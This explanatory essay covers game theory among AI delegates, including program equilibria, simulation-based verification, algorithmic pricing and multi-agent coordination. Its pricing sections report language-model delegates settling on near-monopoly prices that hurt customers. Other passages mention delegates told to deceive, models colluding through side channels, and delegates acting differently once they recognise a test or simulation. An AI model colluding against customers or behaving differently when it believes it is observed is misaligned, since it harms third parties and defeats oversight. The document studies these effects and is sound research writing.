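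All of this assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the difference would cooperate in simulations, defect in the real game and earn 4. Oesterheld's program does not reveal the difference, because the simulated program receives the same input as the real one.

### How many simulations are enough?

Simulating the other side once isn't always enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the other. If the first player sends the money, it doubles to $6, and the receiver either returns $4 or keeps everything.

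Suppose the sender's program simulates the receiver's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. A receiver that always returns the $4 earns $2. But one that returns it 75% of the time would get the money in 75% of games and keep an average of $3 in those games, so it would earn an average of $2.25 per game. If the sender's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, this receiver earns about $1.69. The receiver then does best to return the $4 every time.

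### Three or more players

Simulation becomes harder when there are two other players. If a program skips simulation with probability *e* = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others, it starts 1.8 simulations on average. Each of these starts another 1.8 on average, so the process may never end. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this, but if that opponent defects, it may only be punishing the third player, so the program cannot determine whom to punish.

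Cooper and colleagues ensure that every chain of simulations ends by having each program first draw a random number of rounds, then simulate all the players as if they had drawn smaller numbers. The programs in effect play a repeated game in simulation and can detect who defected first.

The payoffs this method can support depend on whether the programs have access to the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, the method can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat point. This is almost the same as Tennenholtz's result, but the programs' texts don't have to be identical.

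If each program has only its own random numbers, the programs can't achieve some of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs each independently detect this in their simulations at most three quarters of the time. Both therefore hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases, which leaves the first pirate with an average of at least 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages at least 10.66, which is more than the 10 pieces from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no programs based only on simulation can support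 full cooperation here, apart from programs that punish others by never finishing their run.

The pirates' punishment works only if two of them carry it out together. In some other games, each player's action changes each player's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do, so one player's punishment still hurts the defector even if another player fails to detect the defection. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games, programs that simulate one another can support any feasible payoffs above the threat points, even without shared random numbers.

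### Language models as readers and authors

Until recently, researchers mostly analysed readable programs that people had written by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84% with all the names in the code scrambled.

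Newer models would probably do better, but even a 12% error rate would reduce cooperation. If two programs cooperate only with cooperators, and each misreads the other 12% of the time, both cooperate in 77% of games.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for both sides of a ten-round game. The model wrote ten versions of each program, and before writing each version after the first, it could see the opponent's previous one. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first version and much less in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. When the researchers told the model to deceive, some of its programs included feints, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

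These results are weak evidence about Tennenholtz's one-shot game, because a program can learn from its opponent's moves over ten rounds, but in a single round it can use only its opponent's text.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) used strategies written as short prose documents instead of code. One player decides whether to split 60 units equally with another or take them all, and the other has no say. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy implied. Glass paired nine strategies with each other and with themselves, in both roles. The winner shared with exactly those players who would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, just behind the one that always shared.

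The model that read the documents, Opus, also affected the results. When two copies of the winning strategy met, its text was consistent with both sharing and taking, and Opus chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. They differed on borderline questions, such as whether one strategy counted as reciprocal.

The agreement is high, but Glass chose all nine strategies, and none of their rules involves misleading the reader. A principal with money at stake might write a document that one model interprets as cooperative and another as permission to take everything.

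### Does a prompt reveal as much as short code?

Anyone can read Tennenholtz's one-line program and work out what it will do against any opponent. A language model's prompt is much less informative, because the model's behaviour also depends on its settings and its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Nobody can predict a large model's replies by reading its weights.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information about the other side's program makes no difference if each player could always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player likes. In that case, if nobody randomises over programs, program equilibria can support only the outcomes of ordinary Nash equilibria. Publishing a prompt therefore doesn't commit a principal to anything if the principal can secretly replace the model with one that acts differently on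 the same prompt. Publishing test results has the same weakness if the delegate can recognise a test and act differently in a real negotiation.

Incomplete information about an opponent can still make cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues simulated games among eight simple programs that received only an imprecise signal of which opponent they faced. When the programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, full cooperation became an equilibrium once a signal based on the programs' behaviour removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent. When they required certainty, the signal had to identify the opponent exactly. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy programs are very different from language models.

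Language models can read the weights of tiny networks. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a mid-sized DeepSeek model all 1,218 weights of small networks that play repeated games. In 62 of 66 replies, the model correctly wrote out the rule that the network followed. When Crayton altered one of a network's outputs and asked where its play first went wrong, the model answered correctly in only 5 of 18 replies. Finding such an error is closer to what a wary opponent would have to do, since a dishonest principal might hide one exception in an otherwise cooperative delegate.

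An opponent that can't read a delegate can try to infer its strategy from how it plays. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to reconstruct 75 hidden programs for five games. The models watched each program play and could design opponents to test it. On average, they closed between 34% and 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the hidden one. No model matched more than 7 of the 75 programs almost perfectly, although the programs were at most a few hundred lines long.

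An opponent learns especially little about threats from watching ordinary play, because a successful threat deters the offers that would trigger it, such as the low ones in the ten-unit game. The opponent would have to make a low offer deliberately to see whether the program refuses it.

Simulation may be the most practical way to check a language-model delegate, since it works even on programs that nobody can interpret. The other side would need to run the same model with the same prompt and settings, often enough to catch rare behaviour. If a delegate defects in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 simulations will show no defections. The delegate must also be unable to detect that it is in a simulation, which is harder to ensure for a language model because it may detect small differences in its surroundings.

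Letting the other side read or run a delegate can also hurt its principal in bargaining. A buyer who reads the seller's limit in a prompt can exploit it, as Liu's counterparties did, and one who can run the delegate as often as they like could find the limit by trying different offers. The seller would rather prove only that the delegate will refuse anything below a certain price, and keep everything else private. Cooper and colleagues describe a related program by DiGiovanni and Clifton, which uses simulation to let both sides commit to disclosing information to each other.

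## Can programs reach an outcome that no principal asked for?

Programs that read one another's code can cooperate because their programmers wrote them to. Most pricing programs have access only to their rivals' prices, and their principals may never have thought about cooperation, but the programs can still arrive at prices that nobody chose. Pricing offers the best evidence of how this happens because researchers have studied it in both simulations and real markets.

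### A $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes watching the two prices rise every day.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

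*0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268*.

At that rate, a $100 book passes $1 million in 39 rounds, since 1.268³⁹ is about 10,500. Eisen's figures fit the two rules closely. Starting from bordeebook's early price of $3,536,675.57, eight more rounds under the rules give a price within $100 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's. If the spiral had begun near those prices, it would have run for about seven weeks before anyone noticed.

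Each rule made some sense by itself. Eisen guesses that profnath wanted to offer the cheapest new copy, and that bordeebook didn't own the book and charged enough to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it. Neither seller could have foreseen a price of $23 million without knowing the other's rule, but both could have seen that a rule based only on someone else's price has no upper limit. Either seller could have stopped the spiral by setting a maximum price, whatever the other did.

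### Competitive and monopoly prices

The book sellers presumably lost sales. Customers have more to fear from programs that settle on high prices people will still pay. Economists measure how high such prices are by comparing them with two benchmarks, which are easiest to explain using the simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

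Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium if they competed only once, in which each firm would charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 per 100 potential customers. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each firm per 100 potential customers.

Two separate firms can't simply settle on 1.92, because each is tempted to cut its price. Under the market's formulas, a firm that cuts to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns 41.0 in that round, and the rival earns 20.2. But if the cut leads to even one round at the competitive price, the firm that cut earns about 11.5 less in that round than if both had stayed at 1.92, which is more than the 7.2 it gained. High prices can therefore last if each firm expects the other to respond to a cut. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms do it without communicating.

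### How a simple program learns to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a program that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The programs knew nothing about the market, and nobody told them to collude. Each could charge any of 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs of prices, so a program keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry *Q(s, a)* estimates the total future profit from charging price *a* after seeing the pair of prices *s*. After each round, the program updates one entry:

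*new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]*

*π* is the profit the program just earned, *s′* is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is the highest entry for that pair. The learning rate *α* sets how far one result moves an entry, and *δ* is the weight on future profit. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95, the old entry is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest entry for the new prices is 5.2. The part in brackets is then 0.3 + 4.94 = 5.24, and the entry rises from 5 to 5.036.

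The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks a price at random to test its effect. In the main experiment, all its choices were random at first. The share of random choices fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds and to about 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

*Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*,

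which is 0 with full competition and 1 with a perfect monopoly. Over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment it averaged 85%, so each firm earned about 32 instead of 22.3. With three firms the gain was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The forced cut lowered the profits of the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

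The programs earned much less when such responses couldn't work. The profit gain fell to 16% when *δ* was 0.35, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

### Objections to the simulations

These programs learn slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at one price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. They tested the second point by pairing each trained program with a new partner. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The gain then returned to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. This reply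 is only partly convincing, because the new partners had trained in an identical market, and a real market would differ from the simulation.

Another objection is that prices may be high because the programs haven't explored enough to discover that cutting prices would raise their profits. Earlier researchers had found high prices even among programs with no memory and no concern for the future, which suggests a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore calculated each program's best reply to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the main sessions, both programs were playing best replies, and on average the programs earned only 0.2% less profit than a best reply would have earned. Poor learning can't explain much of the 85%, at least once the programs have settled. A smarter rival might still exploit them while they are learning.

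Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, and the profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It was still 70% when programs could choose among 100 prices, and it fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. But all of these programs used Q-learning, and programs of different kinds may find it harder to coordinate. Calvano and colleagues mention that firms might choose the settings strategically, which would turn the choice into a design game.

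A firm could not have worked out the final strategies from the learning rule, because they differed from session to session. The high prices were much more predictable, and anyone who had run the program against a copy of itself would have found them.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Software that learns to set prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations must also report every price change to the authorities in real time. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it gives pricing programs the same information.

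Nobody published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them explain the method in Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for abrupt changes in four things:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors
- how it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it reacted to local weather

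The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for a decision at the brand's headquarters, which an individual manager doesn't control. They estimated that adoption raised margins (retail price minus wholesale price) by roughly 15%.

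The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. Adopters also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but not a rival's price increase. Speed of response was one of the signs used to identify adopters, so the method may partly account for the faster matching, but it doesn't explain why only cuts were matched faster.

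The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated a 9% rise in margins. They also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the programs, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn.

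Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, used records of which software each Swedish station had and when, rather than inferring adoption. Stations that used AI had somewhat lower margins on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This probably doesn't conflict with the German results. Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, so most of them probably faced competitors without it, and in Germany margins didn't rise in that situation either. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) also described such pricing as experimental and warned that competition could weaken if it spread.

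German station owners could have expected higher profits, since software suppliers advertised them. They had less reason to expect that the gain would depend on what a nearby competitor installed. It also isn't clear whether rivals were using the same program. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software German stations widely adopted. If one program sets prices for several competitors using data from all of them, it can coordinate their prices directly, without having to learn tacit collusion.

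### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need a long training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 delegates into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds, or 25 hours at one price every five minutes. Each delegate could see the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and it wrote itself notes for the next round. The prompt didn't give the demand formula or mention that the competitor was a program.

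Fish and colleagues told every delegate to maximise long-run profit and explore different prices, and compared two endings to the prompt. In the "profit" version, they repeated the goal and told the delegate not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting" version, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. They ran each version 21 times, with the same wording for both firms.

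Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to much higher ones. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, together with two later tests:

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive benchmark** | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting wording** | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting wording plus a preference for early profit** | 1.69 | 28.3 |
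| **GPT-4, profit wording** | Higher, sometimes above monopoly | Close to monopoly |
| **GPT-5.2, profit wording** | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| **Monopoly benchmark** | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Fish and colleagues asked delegates given each wording of the prompt whether setting a lower price than the competitor would usually lead to more sales, and the delegates said yes every time. The difference therefore wasn't caused by one prompt including a fact that the other left out.

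A similar change affected bidding delegates in first-price auctions. Their average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that low bids make wins more profitable, and 0.6% when it stressed that high bids win more often.

### Do the delegates avoid price wars?

The delegates' notes sometimes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid, and more often with the profit wording. To test whether such notes affect the price, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced a delegate's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Inserting a plan to undercut the competitor instead lowered them by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't be the whole explanation. The notes do influence the price, but 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

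Fish and colleagues also interpret the delegates' behaviour as rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. When a competitor's price fell by 0.10, delegates with the profit wording charged only about 0.01 less in the next round. If the competitor stayed 0.10 lower, the estimates imply that they would eventually charge about 0.02 less. If both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for good while the other drifts down to 1.78, the firm that cut its price earns 34.5 instead of 32.7. These estimates are averages and could hide sharp reactions to large cuts, but the high prices seem to last partly because the delegates seldom test whether undercutting would work.

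A test with one delegate of each kind supports this reading. The delegate with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more than its competitor. That doesn't prove that a principal should switch to the undercutting wording, because switching is worthwhile in the design game only if it earns the principal more than the near-monopoly profit available when both sides use the profit wording. Still, principals who keep adjusting their prompts might compete away some of the gain.

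### Newer models and other instructions

Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the profit wording in February 2026 on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Prices averaged 1.79, still well above the competitive level. Profits averaged 27.2 per firm, but two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between firms, rounds or runs.

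In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that wording had the same effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, though DeepSeek's prices were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the delegates' profits brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the clear difference between the two wordings. Adding a competitor that set random prices had the largest effect.

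Prices hardly changed when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that early profit is always preferable to later profit, although one might expect delegates that care less about the future to collude less. GPT-4's notes mentioned price wars more often after this instruction. But they didn't specify how strong the preference should be. According to Calvano and colleagues, firms in this market can in theory sustain monopoly prices unless they value the next round's profit at less than about 40% of the current round's, so a mild preference for early profit shouldn't make much difference.

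*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested an extreme preference by pairing a patient delegate with one told to maximise only immediate profit. The short-sighted delegate tried to undercut its competitor, which made high prices harder to sustain. Real firms with different time horizons may therefore collude less than two copies of the same delegate.

The problem may be worse in other settings. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which models that could communicate by means other than prices used those means to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study in which language-model firms divided up markets without communicating, each specialising in different goods. It also cites work by Affonso on shopping delegates, in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the delegates' biases. The principals who lost were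 the shoppers, who got worse purchases than they had asked for.

### What a merchant could have known

The Amazon sellers would surely have changed their rules if they had known what would happen. A merchant whose delegate keeps prices high might leave the instruction alone, because the merchant asked for long-run profit and got it. The customers, who had no say in the instruction, pay the high prices.

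Before these experiments were published, an honest merchant would have had little reason to expect collusion. Asking the model might not have helped, since ChatGPT answered that it wouldn't lead a seller to collude when Fish and colleagues asked it in 2024. They conclude that several merchants could act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

Such cases may be hard to address under competition law. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities usually look for communication between firms, and that in most jurisdictions a firm wouldn't break the law merely by adopting pricing software on its own. They suggest that authorities could instead test a program in simulated markets to see whether it punishes price cuts.

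Merchants can run a similar test themselves. A few hundred simulated rounds would have revealed the high prices in Fish and colleagues' market, so such prices are becoming harder to call unforeseeable. But a merchant can only guess which model and prompt its competitors use, and the mixed pairs show that a delegate may charge a different price when its competitor's prompt changes.

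## Can the outcome be predicted from the delegates' designs?

Knowing every program in a market is sometimes enough to predict the outcome. Anyone who had seen both booksellers' rules could have worked out what *The Making of a Fly* would cost on any later day of the price spiral. But the same designs can allow several outcomes, and principals usually have to choose a delegate before they know the other delegates' designs.

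### More than one equilibrium

Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, but many games have several. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two principals each choose a format for their delegates' messages. Principal 1 has a powerful language model and prefers ordinary language. Principal 2 has a weaker model and prefers a structured format. If the formats differ, the delegates misunderstand each other and both principals lose:

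| | Principal 2: language | Principal 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Principal 1: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both choosing language is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the structured format. In a third equilibrium, each picks its own favourite with probability 7/12. The formats then clash 51% of the time, and each principal averages 0.92, far less than the 3 it would get if both used the format it likes less.

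The payoffs give no reason to expect one format over the other. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) call the choice among equilibria "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem" and warn that players may not reach an equilibrium at all.

A coin toss that both sides can see would be a fair way to choose the format, because the principals' positions mirror each other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that lopsided games are harder. In one of their games, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose option A, 2 and 2 if both choose option B, and nothing if their choices differ. Option A gives the higher total, while option B is better for whoever gets less. A coin toss between them gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, another well-known standard of fairness.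 If two principals build their delegates around different standards, each reasonable, the delegates could choose different options and both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues trained delegates with methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired delegates that had trained separately. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, these pairs usually cooperated. In the lopsided games, pairs that shared a standard of fairness did slightly worse than delegates that had trained together, while pairs with different standards did much worse. A delegate's results with its training partner therefore didn't reliably predict its results with a new partner.

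Delegates that could switch between standards failed only when they had no standard in common. But a flexible delegate gives way to a stubborn one, so a principal who expects flexible opponents has a reason to send a stubborn delegate.

### Demands that clash

Two delegates can lock in demands that cannot both be met. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers the conflict.

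The demands can clash even if both principals choose sensibly. Suppose each can tell its delegate to demand 60% or 40%. Two demands of 60% leave both with nothing, and two demands of 40% lead to an even split. If the other side demands 60% with probability *q*, the two instructions earn on average

*60(1 − q)* for demanding 60%, and *40q + 50(1 − q)* for demanding 40%.

The higher demand is better whenever *q* is below 20%. Two principals who each see a 10% chance that the other will be tough should therefore both be tough, and both will get nothing.

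An outsider who saw both instructions would predict this failure immediately, but the principals can't, because each has to choose an instruction before seeing the other's.

### Learning that never settles

Delegates that meet many times might reach an equilibrium by learning, and economists have often used this argument to defend the Nash equilibrium as a prediction. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that learning doesn't always lead to equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe his example, a game similar to rock-paper-scissors with a single equilibrium. Each player keeps choosing the best reply to the other's past moves. Unless they start exactly at the equilibrium, they spiral away from it and end up cycling through six combinations of moves.

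*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents a broader theorem that in some games no learning process converges to the Nash equilibria. Its implications are limited, though. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains that the theorem uses a strict definition of convergence and relies on "degenerate" games, while almost all games are non-degenerate.

Learning can also become chaotic, with tiny differences at the start growing until nobody can predict what happens later. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) shows this in rock-paper-scissors. The players gradually shift towards moves that have done better than average. When ties scored zero for both players, their strategies followed regular loops. When a tie gave one player 0.25 and the other −0.25, some starting points still led to loops and others to chaos. In one chaotic case,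 small differences grew by about 5% per unit of time. At that rate, a gap of one part in a million grows to one part in ten after about 235 units.

Larger games offer more room for this. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each and payoffs drawn at random. Each move *i* has a score *Qᵢ*, and a player picks it with a probability proportional to *e^(βQᵢ)*, so a higher *β* makes the player favour successful moves more strongly. After each step,

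*new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + the average payoff of move i against the other player's current strategy*.

The setting *α* controls how fast players forget. With an *α* of 0.01, a result counts half as much after 69 steps. Play tended to settle when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was roughly the other's loss. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, it tended to keep cycling or become chaotic. Play is less likely to settle when there are more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer calculated in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) that in games with very many moves, the range of settings for which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

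Whether learning will settle is easier to predict than what it will do if it doesn't. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) models players who always make the best reply to the other's last move. They end up at an equilibrium or in a cycle. The relative size of these cycles explains over 75% of the variation in how often several more realistic learning rules fail to settle. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an efficient test for whether players in a particular cycle will return to it after a small disturbance.

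Averages can be predictable too. Sato and colleagues note that even chaotic players of rock-paper-scissors earn the equilibrium payoff on average. But a predictable average can hide a large loss. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied large populations choosing between two options that become more costly as more people use them. If the options differ and people learn fast, behaviour becomes chaotic. The average number of people using each option still matches the equilibrium, but their average cost is higher than at equilibrium.

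To see why, suppose driving either of two roads takes one minute for each percent of drivers who use it. If half of the drivers take each road, everyone needs 50 minutes. If the split alternates between 80–20 and 20–80, each road still carries half of the drivers on average, but the average trip takes 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 minutes.

These results matter for delegates that keep learning, and perhaps for principals who keep revising their instructions. The problem may be less severe in real markets, which have more structure than randomly drawn payoffs. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, for instance, eventually settled into stable behavior.

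### Running the programs against one another

Where theory can't predict a single outcome, researchers can run the programs against each other. This method is called empirical game-theoretic analysis, and Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace it back to work on supply chains and automated trading around 2000. Researchers pick a set of programs, simulate games among them, and put the average payoffs in a table, which they solve like any other game. If they can find a new program that would do better against the solution, they add it and repeat.

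The ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the beginning makes a small example. The table gives the total payoff of the program on the left:

| | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10 | 13 |
| **Tit for tat** | 9 | 30 |

These programs involve no chance, so one run of each pairing is enough. Researchers measure how far a pair of choices is from equilibrium by its regret, which here means the most that either principal could gain by switching programs. If one principal sends a constant defector and the other sends tit for tat, the first could gain 17 by switching and the second could gain 1, so the regret is 17. If both send the same program, the regret is zero, so both such pairs are equilibria.

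Which one a principal should prepare for depends on how common each program is. If a share *s* of opponents use tit for tat, the average payoffs are

- tit for tat: *30s + 9(1 − s) = 9 + 21s*
- always defect: *13s + 10(1 − s) = 10 + 3s*

Tit for tat does better than defecting when 18*s* is greater than 1, that is, when more than 1 in 18 opponents use it. The threshold is this low because tit for tat scores only one point less than a defector would against a defector, but 17 points more against another copy of itself.

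If principals gradually copy whichever program earns more, the outcome depends on the share that starts with tit for tat. At 10%, tit for tat earns 11.1, compared with 10.3 for defectors, and spreads. At 4%, it earns 9.84, compared with 10.12 for defectors, and dies out. If every starting share were equally likely, tit for tat would take over 17 times out of 18. But a market that starts with only defectors will stay that way unless several principals switch at about the same time.

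The method also works for larger games. Wellman and colleagues describe early studies with up to 20 traders and three bidding programs. There are about 3.5 billion ways to assign three programs to 20 traders. But if the traders are interchangeable, only the number using each program matters, which leaves 231 combinations to simulate.

### New programs and new versions

Wellman and colleagues stress that such a table is only a model. It usually covers a small fraction of the possible programs, and its payoffs come from a simulator that may be inaccurate.

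Leaving out a single program can change the prediction. For example, tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium once principals can also send a version that defects in the tenth round. That version earns 28 against itself, while a program that starts defecting one round earlier earns 29 against it but only 26 against itself.

Each further step of this kind gains one point for a principal who switches alone, but lowers everyone's payoff by two points once everyone has copied it. After ten steps the program defects in every round, and everyone earns 10. The table with two programs had an equilibrium worth 30 to each principal, but in the table with all eleven, the only equilibrium in which everyone chooses the same program is the one where everyone always defects.

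The table is harder to fill in for language models because they act partly at random. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) compared ten freely available models in five games. The share of differences the researchers could detect between models levelled off at about 150 runs per pairing. Ten models make 55 pairings, counting each model against itself, so a table for one game would take about 8,250 runs.

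The results also depended heavily on the game. Llama 3.3 70B did best of the ten in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but it was second to last in chicken, where each player wants to dare while the other gives way, and both do badly if both dare.

Updating a model can make part of a table of pairings useless. In chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A supplier that replaced one version with another could therefore turn a delegate that always gives way into one that almost never does. If one model in a table of ten changed, researchers would have to rerun ten of the 55 pairings, and the equilibrium might change too. The prompt's language also matters. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Arabic and Vietnamese prompts often made models more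 likely to adopt a strategy of always defecting.

A principal could instead let software learn from experience which model to send. Mammadli and colleagues tried several such methods, and a simple one that favours models with good results so far did best. But it still did worse in the production game than always sending the best single model. When the opponents also used learning software, variants designed for changing opponents did worse than the simple method.

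### Groups of delegates

A test of one delegate can miss problems that appear in a group. Suppose a delegate makes a certain mistake on 5% of days in testing. If 20 delegates make it independently, about one does so on a typical day, and all 20 almost never do so on the same day. If they are copies that always react the same way, all 20 make the mistake together on 5% of days. The test result is 5% in both cases, but a market might easily absorb one mistake a day and collapse after 20 at once.

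Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude models, which often behaved like such copies. When 30 of them started building a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the models all settled on the same strategy and defected together, which sharply reduced their earnings.

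In another experiment, delegates managed jobs on a system with limited capacity. They tried to get their jobs accepted by polling the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Polling that often might have worked well for a single delegate, so a test with only one could have counted it as a success.

Group size also mattered. Anthropic had between 10 and 80 delegates build a game together and measured what fraction of their proposed changes ended up in the shared code. The fraction fell as groups grew, most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by staying out of one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

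Groups also made poor use of what their members knew. Four delegates chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each delegate also had private facts that together pointed to the better one. A single model with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random choice.

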